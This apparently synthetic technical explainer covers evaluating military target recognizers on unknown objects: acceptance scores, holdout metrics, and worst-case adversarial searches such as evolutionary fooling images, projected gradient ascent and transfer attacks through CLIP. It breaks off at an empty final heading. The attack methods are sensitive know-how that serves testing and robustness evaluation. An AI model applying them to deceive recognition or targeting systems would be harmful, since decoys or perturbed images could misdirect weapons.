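# Adversarial search for unknown inputs that military target recognizers accept as known

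## Recognizers, unknown objects and holdout scores

A target recognizer is a model that takes a sensor image or signal and either assigns it to one of a fixed list of known classes, such as types of vehicle, or rejects it as none of them. Armed forces want these models because their sensors collect far more imagery than people can look through. An unknown object is any real or possible object that belongs to none of the known classes, and a false acceptance occurs when the recognizer gives such an object a known label. In a targeting system, this error can result in a missile being wasted on a decoy or fired at an ambulance.

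Testers usually measure this failure with a holdout test. They keep a fixed sample of unknown objects out of training, run the recognizer on the sample and report an average. In a complementary test, a worst-case search, they use the recognizer's responses to look for unknown inputs that it accepts with high confidence. Both tests depend on the same score, which determines whether the recognizer accepts an input.

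Developers might train a classifier on pictures of ten military vehicle types, including tanks, trucks and personnel carriers. The camera might then pick up an eleventh type that appeared in none of the training pictures, such as an armored ambulance built on a chassis much like that of one of the personnel carriers.

### From logits to an acceptance score

The last layer of the network puts out ten raw numbers, one for each known type. Researchers call them logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z_1 to z_10 into probabilities:

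p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_10))

Suppose the ambulance gets a logit of 5 for the personnel carrier, 2 for one of the trucks and 0 for each of the other eight types. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and eight 1s, which add up to 163.8, so softmax gives "personnel carrier" a probability of about 91%. The ten probabilities must sum to 1, and none of them is for "something else". Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) write in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax "by construction" cannot rule out all the known classes.

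A classifier can assign high confidence to pure noise. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

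The simplest remedy is a threshold. The recognizer computes an acceptance score for each input, names the top class if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise answers "unknown". *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still states the decision rule this way. The oldest common score is the maximum softmax probability, which was 0.91 for the ambulance. This score may still be useful despite the noise experiment, because a score can rank inputs usefully even when it is useless as a probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel compared real digits with noise images, the digit had the higher score in about 90% of pairs. This share is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

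A second common score is the maximum logit. Suppose a real personnel carrier has logits of 12, 9 and eight 7s. The gaps between its logits are the same as the ambulance's, so softmax gives it the same 91%, but its top logit is 12 and the ambulance's is 5. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) proposed the maximum logit in *Open-Set Recognition* because softmax normalizes away much of the information about how strongly the network responded. Unfamiliar images often produce a weaker response. In one of the digit experiments of Dhamija and colleagues, the feature vector that feeds the logits had an average length of about 95 for known test images and 32 for unknown ones.

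Neither score is better in every case. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on a common benchmark. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the maximum logit raised AUROC from 85.2% to 89.6% for unknowns very unlike the known classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it lowered AUROC slightly, from 88.0% to 87.5%, for unknowns that resembled the known classes.

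*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced an early alternative, a layer called OpenMax that adds an "unknown" option to the network's outputs. For each known class, OpenMax stores the average logit vector of the training images that the network classified correctly, plus a statistical model of how far the most distant of those images lie from the average. It then measures how far a new image lies from the averages of the top-ranked classes. The further away the image is, the more OpenMax subtracts from those classes' logits, and it adds the subtracted amount to an "unknown" logit. Softmax then runs over eleven outputs instead of ten. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is too low.

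OpenMax beat softmax with its best threshold by about 4% on a test of 80,000 images, 15,000 of them from 360 categories missing from training. But Bendale and Boult warned that an unseen kind of shark may be too similar to a known one for OpenMax to reject it. An ambulance may be too similar to a personnel carrier in the same way. In the later ImageNet comparison by Zhang and colleagues, OpenMax did better than plain maximum softmax on unknowns far from the known classes (89.3% against 85.2%) and slightly worse on close ones (74.8% against 76.0%).

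### Which unknowns

Researchers study this problem in two fields. Open-set recognition is about spotting new classes of the same kind as the known ones, such as an eleventh type of vehicle when the model was trained on ten. Out-of-distribution detection is about spotting any input unlike the training data, including cows, garden sheds and images from a broken sensor. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), open-set tests usually split one dataset by class and hide some of the classes, while out-of-distribution tests use whole other datasets as unknowns.

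Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found that methods that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's.

An input can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where its class is new, or through covariate shift, where a known class has changed only in appearance. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first with a dog-and-cat classifier that meets a fox, and the second with a dog in a raincoat. A known tank under snow is an example of covariate shift, so the recognizer should accept it. A recognizer that rejects everything odd-looking will do well on many out-of-distribution tests but will wrongly reject known tanks covered in snow.

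Within either field, testers sort unknowns into near and far. For the vehicle classifier, the ambulance is near and the garden shed is far. For CIFAR-10, the OpenOOD benchmark counts other small photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. With ImageNet's thousand varied classes, dividing unknowns by meaning became too ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the unknown datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors, so "near" there partly means "hard". ASH, the strongest of the add-on scoring methods in their ImageNet comparison, reached an AUROC of 95.7% on far unknowns but only 78.2% on near ones.

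The public test closest to the vehicle example is probably the Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and colleagues. Its aircraft portion trains a model on 50 variants and tests it on 50 others, graded by their similarity to the training variants. With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC was 90.7% on the easy unknowns and 82.3% on the harder ones. Unknowns similar to the training variants were still difficult in the 2026 comparison by Bahavan and colleagues, which used a different training recipe. The best AUROC across its combinations of training method and score was 87.0% on easy aircraft and 78.0% on hard aircraft.

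### Building and scoring a holdout test

Most of the work in a holdout test is making sure that the recognizer doesn't already know the unknown objects. Developers may train on some unknown objects and tune thresholds on others, so the unknowns used for training, tuning and testing must have no class in common. Zhang and colleagues found that in the first version of their own benchmark, unknown classes from the training set also appeared in the test set, which made the task ordinary classification. They also had to remove stray known objects, including 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR's classes in one of the datasets used as unknowns for CIFAR-10. Object detectors, which find things in a scene before naming them, need a similar precaution. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes the usual protocol, in which the unknown images contain no known classes, so every detection in them counts as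 an error.

A holdout score can mislead even when the training and test unknowns come from separate classes. Outlier Exposure, a method that trains the network on real examples of unknowns, scored almost perfectly on the standard small benchmarks but struggled on larger ones. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the early success to training unknowns that happened to resemble the test unknowns. A buyer who lets a supplier see the style of the test images in advance risks a similarly inflated score.

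The scoring is simple arithmetic, illustrated here with invented acceptance scores for the vehicle classifier on 20 pictures of known types and 10 of unknown objects.

| Pictures | Acceptance scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| 20 of known types | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83, 0.81, 0.78, 0.55 |
| 5 near unknowns (ambulances, bulldozers) | 0.94, 0.89, 0.80, 0.71, 0.58 |
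| 5 far unknowns (sheds, livestock) | 0.66, 0.52, 0.44, 0.37, 0.31 |

The threshold is set at 0.78 so that the recognizer accepts 95% of known objects, here 19 of the 20. Three of the ten unknown objects score at least 0.78, so the false acceptance rate is 30%. Researchers call this figure FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate.

The name can refer to two different measures. Zhang and colleagues treat the unknowns as the positive class, so their figure is the share of known objects that the system rejects when it catches 95% of the unknowns. To catch that many of these ten unknowns, it must reject all of them, which requires a threshold above 0.94. That threshold also rejects 11 of the 20 known vehicles, so the figure is 55%, whereas the other convention gives 30% for the same scores.

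AUROC is the share of known-unknown picture pairs in which the known picture scores higher, so it needs no threshold. Here that is 177 of 200 pairs, or 88.5%. AUROC is popular partly because it stays the same when the positive class is swapped. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) names AUROC and FPR95 as the standard measures, but some papers now report only AUROC. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026), for example, reports near and far AUROC but not FPR95.

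Reporting AUROC is awkward for a buyer, since a fielded system runs at one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them. It also doesn't measure whether the recognizer labels the known vehicles correctly. Dhamija and colleagues addressed both problems with the open-set classification rate, or OSCR. At each threshold they compute the share of known objects that the recognizer both accepts and labels correctly, and plot it against the false acceptance rate. If the classifier mislabeled two of the known vehicles in the table, the ones scoring 0.85 and 0.55, then at the threshold of 0.78 it would accept and correctly label 18 of 20, or 90%, with a 30% false acceptance rate. Later papers often report the area under the whole curve, which in this example would be 82.5%, six points below the AUROC.

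The curve can be more informative than the area under it, because a system that performs well at a lenient threshold may have no usable strict one. Dhamija and colleagues showed an ordinary softmax digit classifier about 10,000 characters from the Devanagari script. At a threshold where it accepted 10% of these characters as digits, it accepted and correctly named 90% of real digits. That figure fell to 8% when it accepted 1% of the characters, and to zero at 0.1%.

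### What the average leaves out

Even apart from the statistical uncertainty of a rate measured on ten pictures, the 30% in the example depends on which unknowns the testers collected. The recognizer accepted three of the five near unknowns and none of the far ones. The same recognizer would have had an expected rate of 6% if the testers had collected one near unknown for every nine far ones, and 60% if they had collected only near ones. The measured rate matches the failure rate in use only if the sample resembles the operational distribution, which is the mix of objects and conditions the system will meet, weighted by how often each occurs.

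Collecting more unknowns does not fix this by itself. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, performance fell by only about 0.6%. Choosing unknown classes closer in meaning to the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6%. The choice of unknowns matters far more than their number, but testers can only choose from objects that somebody has photographed. They will also miss an object such as an armored ambulance if nobody thinks to include it. Dhamija and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many unknown classes, so any sample covers only a tiny fraction of them.

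An opponent makes the problem worse by choosing objects deliberately rather than at random. Someone who wants the system to waste missiles needs to find only one cheap object that scores 0.94 as a target, and can then build fifty of them. Bendale and Boult faced a similar problem when they designed their experiments. They left out adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that the network mislabels them, because the result would have depended mostly on which images they chose to generate. They wrote, "We know of no meaningful distribution for that."

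## What the search looks for and where it may look

A worst-case search returns the highest acceptance score it finds rather than an average, so it needs no distribution over unknown objects. Testers still have to decide which inputs the search may consider, and the meaning of a failure depends heavily on that choice. A buyer should worry much more about a garbage truck that scores 0.99 as a tank than about a square of colored speckles with the same score.

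### The search problem

Let s(x) be the acceptance score of an input x, and t the recognizer's threshold. The search tries to

maximize s(x) over all x in F with V(x) = 1

The feasible set F contains the inputs that the search may consider. The validity check V gives 1 if an input is truly unknown and could reach the sensor, and 0 otherwise. Any valid input with s(x) ≥ t is a false acceptance. Testers have to settle the objective, the feasible set, the validity check, how much access they get to the recognizer, and the query budget, which is the number of inputs they may run through it.

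The search's objective should be the score that the fielded system compares with its threshold. In an example from Bendale and Boult, softmax labels a meaningless pattern a baseball with a probability of 1.0, while OpenMax gives the same label 0.00. Whoever made the pattern was trying to raise the softmax score, so a search aimed at OpenMax's own score might do better. Bendale and Boult expect that search to be harder, because the image would also have to keep the scores of the other 999 classes in their usual proportions.

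The validity check keeps the search from counting a known target as a success. Without it, a search for high tank scores could end at a picture of a real tank, since training raises the scores of such pictures.

Access to the model mostly affects how efficient the search is. White-box testers can use the model's gradients to find the change that raises the score fastest, while black-box testers have to learn this from the outputs, one query at a time. The query budget can determine the result. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) searched for images that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, would assign to each of its 1,000 classes. One method reached a median confidence of 26% with 8,000 queries per class and 99.9% with 50,000. The paper counted 65% of the classes as fooled even in the shorter run, so its definition of success can't have required high confidence. A search's success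 rate is therefore hard to interpret without the query budget and the threshold for success.

The best score found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A search that finds no failures may have stopped too early, and only a certificate can rule them out.

### Targeted and untargeted search

A targeted search maximizes the score of one chosen class, s_k(x). An untargeted search maximizes the largest score over all known classes, max_k s_k(x), so any known label counts as success. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of a cat picture that a targeted attacker needs labeled "dog" and an untargeted attacker needs labeled anything except "cat".

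An unknown object has no correct known label, so an untargeted search succeeds if the classifier gives the object any known label. A classifier that can't reject anything always does this, so the search would succeed on its first input. Partly for this reason, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, used only targeted searches when they started from unknown images. A threshold solves this problem, because an untargeted search then succeeds only if some class scores at least t.

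The untargeted maximum can never be lower than a targeted one over the same inputs, so testers shouldn't compare success rates across the two. Sehwag and colleagues picked their target classes at random or took the class with the lowest starting score. A military buyer would do better to pick the classes for which a false acceptance would do the most harm. Mistaking a bulldozer for a missile launcher may have very different consequences from mistaking it for a supply truck, and an opponent who wants to draw fire will try to make the recognizer report a launcher.

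### Images that no person would recognize

The best-known unrestricted search is the evolutionary algorithm in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). For each class, the algorithm keeps the image that the classifier has scored highest so far. It picks one of these images at random, changes it slightly and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than the image kept for that class, it replaces that image.

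The search used two image encodings. In the direct encoding, every pixel value can change independently, which produces something like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's color from its position, which produces regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

Within 50 generations, the search produced static that a classifier of handwritten digits labeled as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, though 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that it labeled with at least 99% confidence. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence in natural photographs. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the patterns would therefore have rejected many real photographs too.

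Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognizable pictures but got repeated fragments that set a class apart, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Their explanation is that a classifier only has to draw boundaries between its classes. The region on the "baseball" side can be far larger than the part that real baseballs occupy, and a search can go far from any real baseball while staying inside that region.

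Newer networks have the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues started from a black image, changed one randomly chosen color value of one pixel at a time, and kept each change that raised the network's confidence in the target class. After 50,000 queries, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed, the median confidence was 98.0% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, a transformer. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) describes single images that score highly for many different captions at once in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

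Evidence on retraining is mixed. When Nguyen and colleagues added their patterns to AlexNet's training data as an extra class, the median confidence of newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Fifteen rounds of the same retraining did not help the digit classifier. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the AlexNet experiment, confidence fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. They retrained just the last layer, which may explain the difference.

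### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for a large family of networks, there must be inputs far from the training data that the network classifies with high confidence. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

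1. For any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the on-off pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and the logit of class k is f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k. Here v_k holds one weight per pixel and a_k is a constant.
2. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so it has finitely many on-off patterns. Each pattern applies in a convex region, which means that a straight line between two points of the region never leaves it.
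3. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward along a straight ray. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't leave one and return to it later, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
4. In that last region the logits are α(v_k·x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of all the others at a constant rate, and softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

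Suppose the ray for the ten-class vehicle recognizer has reached its last region, v_k·x is 2 for "tank" and 1 for each of the other nine classes, and the constants are all zero. The probability of "tank" is then 23% at α = 1, 94% at α = 5 and 99.96% at α = 10. The maximum logit would not help here, because it grows without limit whenever the largest v_k·x is positive.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and ReLU or leaky ReLU units. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights v_k in any region, since they could then stay tied however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction x, but two classes can still tie along a few.

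The theorem's most important condition in practice is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. To test images anyway, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixels back into the allowed range. The median α was between 1.5 and 28 for their four ordinary networks. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still scored above 95% confidence. Training on noise images and the worst variants near them cut that share to between 0% and 3.4% for three of the networks, but only to 50% for the fourth.

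Some newer designs fall outside the theorem. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, keeps a network's expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks that predict numbers. ViT-B/16 also contains layer normalization, yet it was the easiest network for Gupta and colleagues to fool. Bounded logits can still be large enough to produce high confidence. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 12 over every other logit gives a probability above 99%.

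Researchers have also built networks that provably avoid the problem. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combine a classifier with a separate detector of unknowns so that confidence can't approach 100% far from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, make the network maximally uncertain far from the data. These guarantees don't help with an armored ambulance, because its images lie close to the training data.

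An unrestricted search therefore almost always succeeds against an ordinary network. With 50,000 queries per class, the methods that Gupta and colleagues compared fooled each of the three networks on 89% to 100% of the classes. A test that nearly every product fails can't help a buyer choose between products, and it gives almost no information about what will happen when a camera is pointed at a road.

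### Four feasible sets

Testers can restrict the search in several ways.

| Feasible set | What the search varies | What a found failure establishes | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pixels | Every pixel value | High scores exist where there is no object | Could any scene produce this image? |
| Small changes to a real unknown | Pixel values, within a perturbation budget | High scores lie close to this object's image | Could paint, weather or sensor noise make this change? |
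| Plausible generated or simulated objects | Settings of a generative model or simulator | A credible-looking object can pass | Is it really unknown, and would a real sensor record it this way? |
| Real objects | Choice of object, viewpoint and conditions | This object passes | How often will the system meet it? |

Every photograph is an array of pixels, so the highest score over arbitrary pixels can't be lower than the highest score over photographs of real objects. But a high score on arbitrary pixels doesn't imply that any real unknown object would score high, since a recognizer may give 0.99 to colored speckles and still reject every unknown vehicle.

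Arbitrary pixels are a threat mainly if an opponent can feed data directly into the recognizer. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if attackers have an easier way to reach their goal, a contest over misleading inputs probably misses what matters for security. An opponent who can rewrite a missile's sensor data has easier options than evolving an image to fool its recognizer.

A perturbation budget keeps the search close to an image of a real object. Sehwag and colleagues favor having one because it preserves the content of the starting image and measures how close the failures lie to ordinary unknowns. Even a modest budget can change the result completely. In tests by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary digit classifier separated digits from noise images with an AUROC of 99.8%. AUROC fell to 3.1% when a search could change each pixel of the noise by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

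A small budget doesn't guarantee validity, however. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines cases in which a change within the budget alters the true class of the image. The budget may also be stricter than an opponent's real limits, because a decoy's image doesn't have to stay within a few gray levels of an image of an existing object, such as a garden shed.

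Generative models and simulators allow larger changes that still look like objects, but a generator steered toward a high tank score may produce an image of a tank. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found a similar problem with Sinvad, a tool that searches the inputs of a generative model. Sinvad started from house-number images of the digit 5 and looked for versions that the classifier would mislabel. People recognized 90% of the results as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so most of the apparent errors were correct answers.

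A search over real objects probably finds the fewest failures per query, and every query may require a field trial. But each confirmed failure shows that the recognizer mistakes a real object for a known one, provided that the object belongs to no known class, as in a holdout test.

### Hard cases for the validity check

Testers should write the validity rule before the search begins, because the awkward cases tend to have the highest scores.

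A known tank with extra armor panels bolted on is still a tank, so a high score is correct and the tank is not a valid find. Rebuilt vehicles are harder to judge, because an image can't establish whether a personnel carrier converted into an ambulance still belongs to the known class. The class list therefore has to state whether a class covers a chassis, a role or both. For a targeting system, role seems the better choice, since the laws of war protect an ambulance whatever its chassis.

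A recognizer that accepts a plywood decoy as a tank has made a false acceptance, but judges who see only the picture may also call the decoy a tank and discard the find. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest judged this way. Attackers submit any picture that is clearly a bird or a bicycle, and they win if the model confidently gives it the other label. The judges must agree unanimously on what the picture shows, and ambiguous pictures don't count. This rule works for birds and bicycles, which people can identify by appearance, but it would exclude the decoys that a military buyer most wants to know about. For real and simulated objects, testers should instead take the class from the record of what was in front of the sensor.

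The contest also lets a model decline to answer on any attack, but the model must label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly, so it can't win by rejecting everything. The equivalent for a target recognizer is to fix the threshold, and the share of known vehicles it must accept, before the search starts.

Sometimes an unknown object produces sensor images that are identical to those of a known type, for instance at long range or in poor light. Let P be the distribution of images from the known type and Q the distribution from the unknown object. For any recognizer, including a human one,

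P(accept) − Q(accept) ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of images. If the two distributions are identical, TV is zero, and a recognizer that accepts 95% of the personnel carriers also accepts at least 95% of the lookalikes. To accept only 5% of the lookalikes, it would have to reject at least 95% of the carriers. If TV is 0.3, a recognizer that accepts 95% of the carriers still accepts at least 65% of the lookalikes.

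Retraining cannot overcome this limit, so testers should report such finds separately. A second sensor or a closer look might help. Otherwise, the buyer has to weigh false acceptances against false rejections. If nine in ten of these images come from carriers and one in ten from an ambulance, accepting them all means accepting one ambulance for every nine carriers.

A network may pick up differences that people miss, so a case isn't necessarily hopeless when people can't tell the images apart. To check, testers can train a separate classifier on many images of the two objects and see whether it beats chance on new ones.

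### Who judges validity

Most existing validity checkers test for the wrong property when the goal is to find false acceptances. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently give a label from the classifier's own list, so a car is invalid for a classifier of animals. A search for false acceptances needs roughly the opposite, objects outside that list, so an off-the-shelf checker could discard the unknown objects that testers want to find.

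These checkers also misjudge which inputs are valid. Riccio and Tonella compared two of them with 220 human assessors and found 78% agreement overall, but some results were very poor. On one set of altered digits, a checker rejected 65 of the 75 images that people considered valid and passed all 18 that people considered invalid.

A judge's mistakes matter more in a search, because the search selects for high scores and known vehicles mislabeled as unknown have high scores. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images labeled unknown actually show known vehicles. A recognizer that accepts 95% of known vehicles and 1% of unknown objects will accept 95 of the 100 known vehicles and 99 of the 9,900 unknown objects, so nearly half of its apparent failures will be labeling errors. *DILLEMA* (2025), which generates altered versions of labeled photographs, reports a milder effect. People confirmed the intended label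 for 99.7% of a random sample, but for only 82.7% of the images that the classifier got wrong.

A judge who is too strict discards real failures. *VLTest* (2026) evaluated an automated filter for altered images used to test models that answer questions about pictures. The original answer was still correct for 95.4% of the images that the filter passed, but the filter also discarded about 9% of the images whose original answer was still correct. If a filter for target recognizers tends to discard strange-looking vehicles, the test will miss failures among the objects that are hardest to anticipate.

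Automated screening can still save work. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a checker that decides the clear cases and refers the uncertain ones to a person. *SCOOTER* (2025), a study of manipulated images with 346 human participants, found that the AI model GPT-4o could consistently flag the output of four of six attack methods, so it is useful for initial screening but not for final decisions.

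When an image has no real or simulated object behind it, people who know the vehicles should make the final judgment, and they should work blind. The annotators for *VLTest* decided on the right answer before they saw the model's, and they didn't know which search method had produced the image. Brown and colleagues let the owners of a defeated model appeal the judges' decision, which seems sensible when a contract depends on the outcome.

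Judges also need an "unsure" option. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports the share of images marked "unsure" as a separate ambiguity score. If judges confirm 40 finds from 100 search attempts, reject 50 and can't decide on 10, the search success rate is between 40% and 50%, and testers should report that range.

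## Perturbing images of unknown objects

If the vehicle recognizer correctly rejects a photograph of an armored ambulance, a tester can search for altered versions of the photograph, within a perturbation budget, that the recognizer accepts as a personnel carrier. The tester can then see how little the pixels have to change to cause the error. Researchers have studied this kind of worst-case search more than any other.

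### Projected gradient ascent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient ascent. Most papers call it projected gradient descent (PGD) because they write the same procedure as minimizing a loss. Let x be the original photograph, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any pixel. Let L be the quantity to be increased, such as the acceptance score.

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel of x. The result is the starting point, x_0.
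2. Compute the gradient of L, which gives the effect on L of a small increase in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step η, up or down, in whichever direction raises L.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the highest-scoring image. Then restart from a new random point.

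Steps 2 to 4 make up a single update:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + η · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used typical settings of ε = 8/255, a step size of η = 2/255 and ten steps. This ε lets each pixel change by up to eight of 255 gray levels. Four steps can take a pixel from its original value to the limit, and the other six let it reverse direction if the gradient changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the crudest version and takes a single step of size ε.

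Each run of the search climbs to the nearest peak, so restarting from another point may lead to a higher one. A tester who only wants to know whether a false acceptance exists can stop once the score reaches the threshold, but one who wants the highest score should use every step.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. Suppose a recognizer for one class multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, sums the results to get a logit z, and reports a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The ambulance gets a logit of −1, so the confidence is 0.27 and the recognizer rejects it.

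Changing pixel i by δ_i changes the logit by w_i·δ_i. If no pixel may change by more than 0.02, the best choice is to raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. With a mean absolute weight of 0.02, the logit rises by

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4

The logit is now 3 and the confidence 0.95, although each pixel has moved by only about five gray levels.

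Random changes of the same size barely change the confidence, because most of them cancel out. If every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, the typical change in the logit is 0.02 × 0.02 × √10,000, or 0.04, which leaves the confidence between 0.26 and 0.28. A holdout test with noisy photographs would therefore miss the problem.

Tuning a linear model for accuracy doesn't remove the weakness. Megyeri (2023), in *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning*, found that the penalty on large weights that gives the best accuracy is very different from the one that gives the best resistance to such changes. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, but it changes as the image changes, so several small steps usually work better than one big one.

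### Choosing what to maximize

As in any worst-case search, L should be the rejection score, which the recognizer compares with its threshold. The probability of the label that the tester wants can be a poor substitute. For example, if the ambulance has logits of 5 for the personnel carrier, 2 for a truck and 0 for the other eight types, a search could lower the nine smaller logits by 5 each. This would raise the softmax probability of "personnel carrier" from 91% to 99.9%. But the maximum logit would still be 5, so a recognizer that accepts only images with a maximum logit of at least 10 would still reject the ambulance.

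For detectors based on softmax, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, reduce the entropy of the probabilities, which concentrates them on one class. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tried increasing the maximum logit, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability, and the length of the whole logit vector. Increasing the length can fail because a large negative logit also makes the vector longer. If the tester also wants a particular label, such as "missile launcher", one option is to measure how far the image is from being accepted and how far "missile launcher" is from being the top class, then reduce whichever distance is larger.

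In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested how the choice of attack target affects OSAD, a defense whose developers had attacked only its classifier. Attacking the predicted labels cut classification accuracy to 41.9% but left the AUROC for detecting unknowns at 81.3%, close to its unattacked 82.7%. Attacking the rejection score cut AUROC to 54.4% and left classification accuracy at 77.7%. The AUROC figures match the paper's results for perturbed images of known objects, so this comparison probably concerns false rejections. The same mismatch can arise for unknown objects.

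Megyeri found that attacks on unknown images work best when they raise the score the detector uses. If the supplier does not say which score that is, Megyeri's evaluation suggests that a tester can run the attack with several candidate scores and report the lowest AUROC.

### Searching without the weights

Black-box testers can't compute the recognizer's gradient, but they can run the search on a model whose gradient they can compute and try the resulting images on the recognizer. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to respond to similar patterns.

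Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, studied such transfers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Their concern was that many users now download the same few large vision models and use them without further training. An opponent can guess which model a target system contains, or run the search on several likely ones at once. Their search starts from random noise and maximizes

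similarity(image, name of target class) − λ · similarity(image, starting image)

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, computes the similarities. The opponent needs only the name of one known class, not example images or a list of the other classes. The second term pushes the image away from its starting point, which helps it fool other models. Images made with CLIP also fooled systems built on DINOv2, a model trained without text. Because the starting images were noise, the experiment doesn't show that a perturbed image of an ambulance would be accepted as easily. Inkawhich and colleagues leave natural starting images to future work.

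Alternatively, the tester can query the target itself. One way is to estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly in one direction, then the opposite one, and comparing the two scores. Doing this one pixel at a time would take 20,000 queries per step for a 10,000-pixel image, so practical methods either use random directions or, like the Square Attack, drop the gradient and keep whichever random changes raise the score. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) allowed the Square Attack 5,000 queries per image. Sehwag and colleagues used queries to attack Clarifai's commercial content moderation service.

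Transferred images, which are perturbed using a different model, can make a recognizer look safer than it is, so a buyer who tests only with them should treat a good result with caution. ATD, a defense developed by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, had an AUROC of 94.3% with no attack. Its AUROC fell to 86.2% when a white-box search perturbed the unknown images, but only to between 91.4% and 94.0% when the images were perturbed with FGSM on seven other models.

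### What searches found from 2019 to 2023

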